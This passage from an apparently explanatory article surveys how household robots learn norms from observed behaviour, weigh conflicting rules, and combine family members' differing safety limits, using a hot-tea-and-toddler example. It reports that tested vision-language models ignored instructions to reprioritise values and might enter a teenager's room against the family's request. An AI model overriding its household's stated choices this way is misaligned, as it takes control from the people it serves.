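Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, take the reverse approach, letting groups differ in their preferences but giving everyone the same hard constraints. In their test, one simulated group preferred walking on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. Using two groups instead of one raised the score for recovering forbidden cells only from 0.89 to 0.91, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. Like Scobee and Sastry's search, their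 algorithm considers only cells that nobody visited as possible constraints, so the two crossings would prevent it from inferring the playroom constraint.

### Norms and the evidence for them

Research on social norms has long dealt with rules that some people break. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community both follow and demand that others follow. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because many people do it without demanding it of each other.

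Counting trips measures only whether people follow a rule. If the toddler's mother tells off everyone who carries tea through the playroom, her objections are also evidence of a norm, but the count of eight to two leaves them out. Such demands also vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach a context and an evidence interval to each norm. The lower end of the interval is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. An interval from 0 to 1 means that the robot has no evidence, while a narrow one around 0.5 means that it has plenty of evidence and people disagree. For a clear observation, each end changes by

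new value = (1 − p) × old value + p × e

where e is 1 if the observation supports the norm and 0 if it contradicts it, and p is the weight of the new evidence. The weight can depend on how reliable the source is. With p = 0.2, eight detours followed by two crossings give an interval of 0.53 to 0.64 for "no hot tea in the playroom". If the crossings come first, the interval is 0.83 to 0.94. A fixed weight therefore favours recent behaviour, which helps when a toddler has just learned to walk but gives too much influence to a careless trip yesterday.

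The researchers tested their algorithm on the answers of people who had judged which actions were allowed in pictures of places such as a library and a boardroom. Talking was judged acceptable by 42 per cent of them in the library and by all of them in the boardroom. A simulated learner that always had its correct location produced an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library. Another learner had uncertain location data near the boardroom door, so it counted some boardroom observations as evidence about the library. Its interval of 0.57 to 0.78 was narrower but excluded the true figure of 0.42. A home robot that can't detect whether the toddler is in could make the same mistake and blend a strict rule and a relaxed one into a rule that suits neither situation.

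In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) assume that most members of a community obey the same rules while pursuing their own interests. Their learner assigns each candidate rule a probability, which rises when others act against their own interests in a way the rule would explain. A violation lowers the probability but doesn't reduce it to zero.

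In a simulated orchard, the learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules, such as not taking apples from somebody else's land. It considered 68 candidate rules. After 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of the true rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were true. Some of the extra rules overlapped logically with others. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, which was rare because the agents kept cleaning it. The learner also gave a real obligation a probability of only 0.4, because the obligation was hard to fulfil and the agents often failed.

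Assuming shared rules makes learning fast, but the assumption is wrong for a family that disagrees about the playroom. A robot could also try to infer whom each rule applies to. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* investigates how people infer from evidence whether a norm applies to one group or to everyone. At home, "no hot drinks in the playroom" might apply only to the ten-year-old, or also to the adults and the robot.

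### When two rules conflict

A robot may learn several rules that it can't obey at the same time. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) write each rule in temporal logic and give it a weight w. The robot can suspend a rule at step t for a penalty of γᵗw, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

Their simulated vacuum cleaner has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people get hurt (40,000). It finds broken glass that would damage it. If a person has a 12.5 per cent chance of walking in, ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up costs 200, so the robot does that. In another test, it can warn a person who is probably on the phone and then leave the glass where it is. With γ = 0.99,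 this costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. That choice depends on the discount. With γ = 0.999, leaving the glass for ever would cost about 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up.

Enough small violations of weighted norms can outweigh an injury, so the norms act as preferences. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe strict priority levels, where weights decide only between norms on the same level, but all four norms in their tests share one scale. The method becomes impractical with many norms because each can be kept or suspended at every step, so 20 norms give about a million combinations for each physical action.

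*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a method that lets users change the policy for deciding which norm takes precedence. The method also includes permissions, which can generally override obligations. A household could use permissions for exceptions, such as allowing tea in the playroom while the toddler is out.

### General rules with local exceptions

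*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns such exceptions from reported mistakes. It helps a language model decide whether to allow or refuse actions by software agents rather than robots, mostly in cases about privacy, where the right answer depends on local expectations.

A language model turns the reports into broad rules, and the system groups similar cases. If a group contains both allowed and refused cases, the system looks for details that differ between them and writes narrower rules for each. In the tea example, the broad rule might keep hot drinks out of the playroom, while the narrower rules depend on whether the toddler is there.

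The system uses a broad rule only once it has enough evidence. It calculates a lower bound from a Beta distribution at 95 per cent confidence, as Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues do for constraints, and uses the rule if the bound is at least 0.55. With s reports for the rule and c against it, the distribution's parameters are 1 + s and 1 + c. With none against, five reports in favour are enough, but four are not. If the robot counted the family's trips as reports, eight for and two against would give 0.53, so it would not yet use the playroom rule. One more detour would raise the bound above 0.55.

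The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks and measured macro-F1, a score that has a maximum of 1 and falls with both wrong permissions and wrong refusals.

| System | Correct reports | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When reports were correct, removing local rules lowered LiSA's score to 0.931, while removing the evidence requirement hardly changed it. But when a fifth of the reports were reversed, LiSA's score without the evidence requirement fell to 0.854. Local rules therefore help with real differences between situations, and the evidence requirement helps with mistaken reports.

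But the reversed reports were random, while a grandfather who always thinks the playroom is fine will be wrong in the same direction every time. Waiting for five reports is also a poor default when a single scald could cause lasting injury. LiSA allows a lower threshold for rules that refuse than for rules that permit, but the experiments didn't establish how well this controls the balance between wrongly refusing and wrongly permitting.

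### Four ways to combine people's limits

People may still disagree after the robot has allowed for missing knowledge, changed facts and carelessness. Suppose the toddler is in the playroom, and five relatives say how far hot tea must stay from him. Both grandparents say 0.5 metres, his father says 1, his mother says 2, and his ten-year-old sister, who was once scalded, says 3. The playroom route passes 1.2 metres from him, and the hall route passes 2.5 metres away.

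| Rule | Distance required | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Obey everyone's limit | 3 m | None |
| Majority | 1 m | Playroom |
| The parent at home decides | 1 m (father) or 2 m (mother) | Playroom or hall |
| Fixed floor of 1.5 m, with stricter personal limits above it | 2 m | Hall |

A robot that follows everyone's safety restrictions protects the most cautious person, but those restrictions can stop it from doing a task such as bringing tea. Each additional person can only add restrictions, so a robot in a large household may be unable to do anything. Failing to act matters more if the robot is carrying medicine.

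**A majority vote** keeps the robot working, since three of the five accept 1 metre. But the sister is outvoted, and the toddler, who would suffer the burn, has no vote. Counting demonstrations instead of people makes this worse, because it gives more weight to people who make tea more often.

**Authority by role** gives the decision to someone responsible for the child. But the toddler's protection then depends on which parent is at home, even though the danger from the hot tea is the same. A parent may also know less about the danger than a grandparent who used to be a nurse.

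**A fixed floor** sets a minimum distance that nobody in the home can lower. In this example, parents can set stricter limits for their children, and other people can set them for themselves, so the mother's 2 metres apply around the toddler and the sister's 3 metres apply only around the sister herself. The drawback is that someone outside the home has to choose the floor, here 1.5 metres. In a small flat where every route passes closer than that, the robot again can't move, and the family can't fix it.

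The first three rules can fail to protect guests. If a visitor puts a baby down in the hall, nobody has given a demonstration or stated a limit for that baby. The fourth rule, a floor, protects the baby immediately if it covers all small children, but the robot would still have to ask to learn that the visitor has a nut allergy. For severe harms, the floor is the best of the four rules, provided it covers only a few dangers and leaves the rest to the household.

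A robot must also be able to follow whichever rule the household chooses. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 8,707 generated household scenes in which people's values conflict. By default, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. When prompted to put a different value first, they chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time on average. A robot that uses such a model may enter a teenager's room to check for hazards even when the family has asked it to respect the closed door.

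Other researchers have the robot deal with the disagreement when it arises. *COMMET* (2025) describes a system that detects conflicts, such as an order to put an apple in a sink where somebody is washing their hands, and has GPT-4o choose a response based on the user's past preferences. This works for the apple, but it would let one user's preferences decide how close hot tea may come to somebody else's child. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a robot fails if it just carries out one resident's request when it conflicts with another's. To pass, it must name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order of actions or a refusal. In the tea example, the robot could wait in the kitchen, explain that the sister's limit rules out both routes, and ask an adult to collect the cup.
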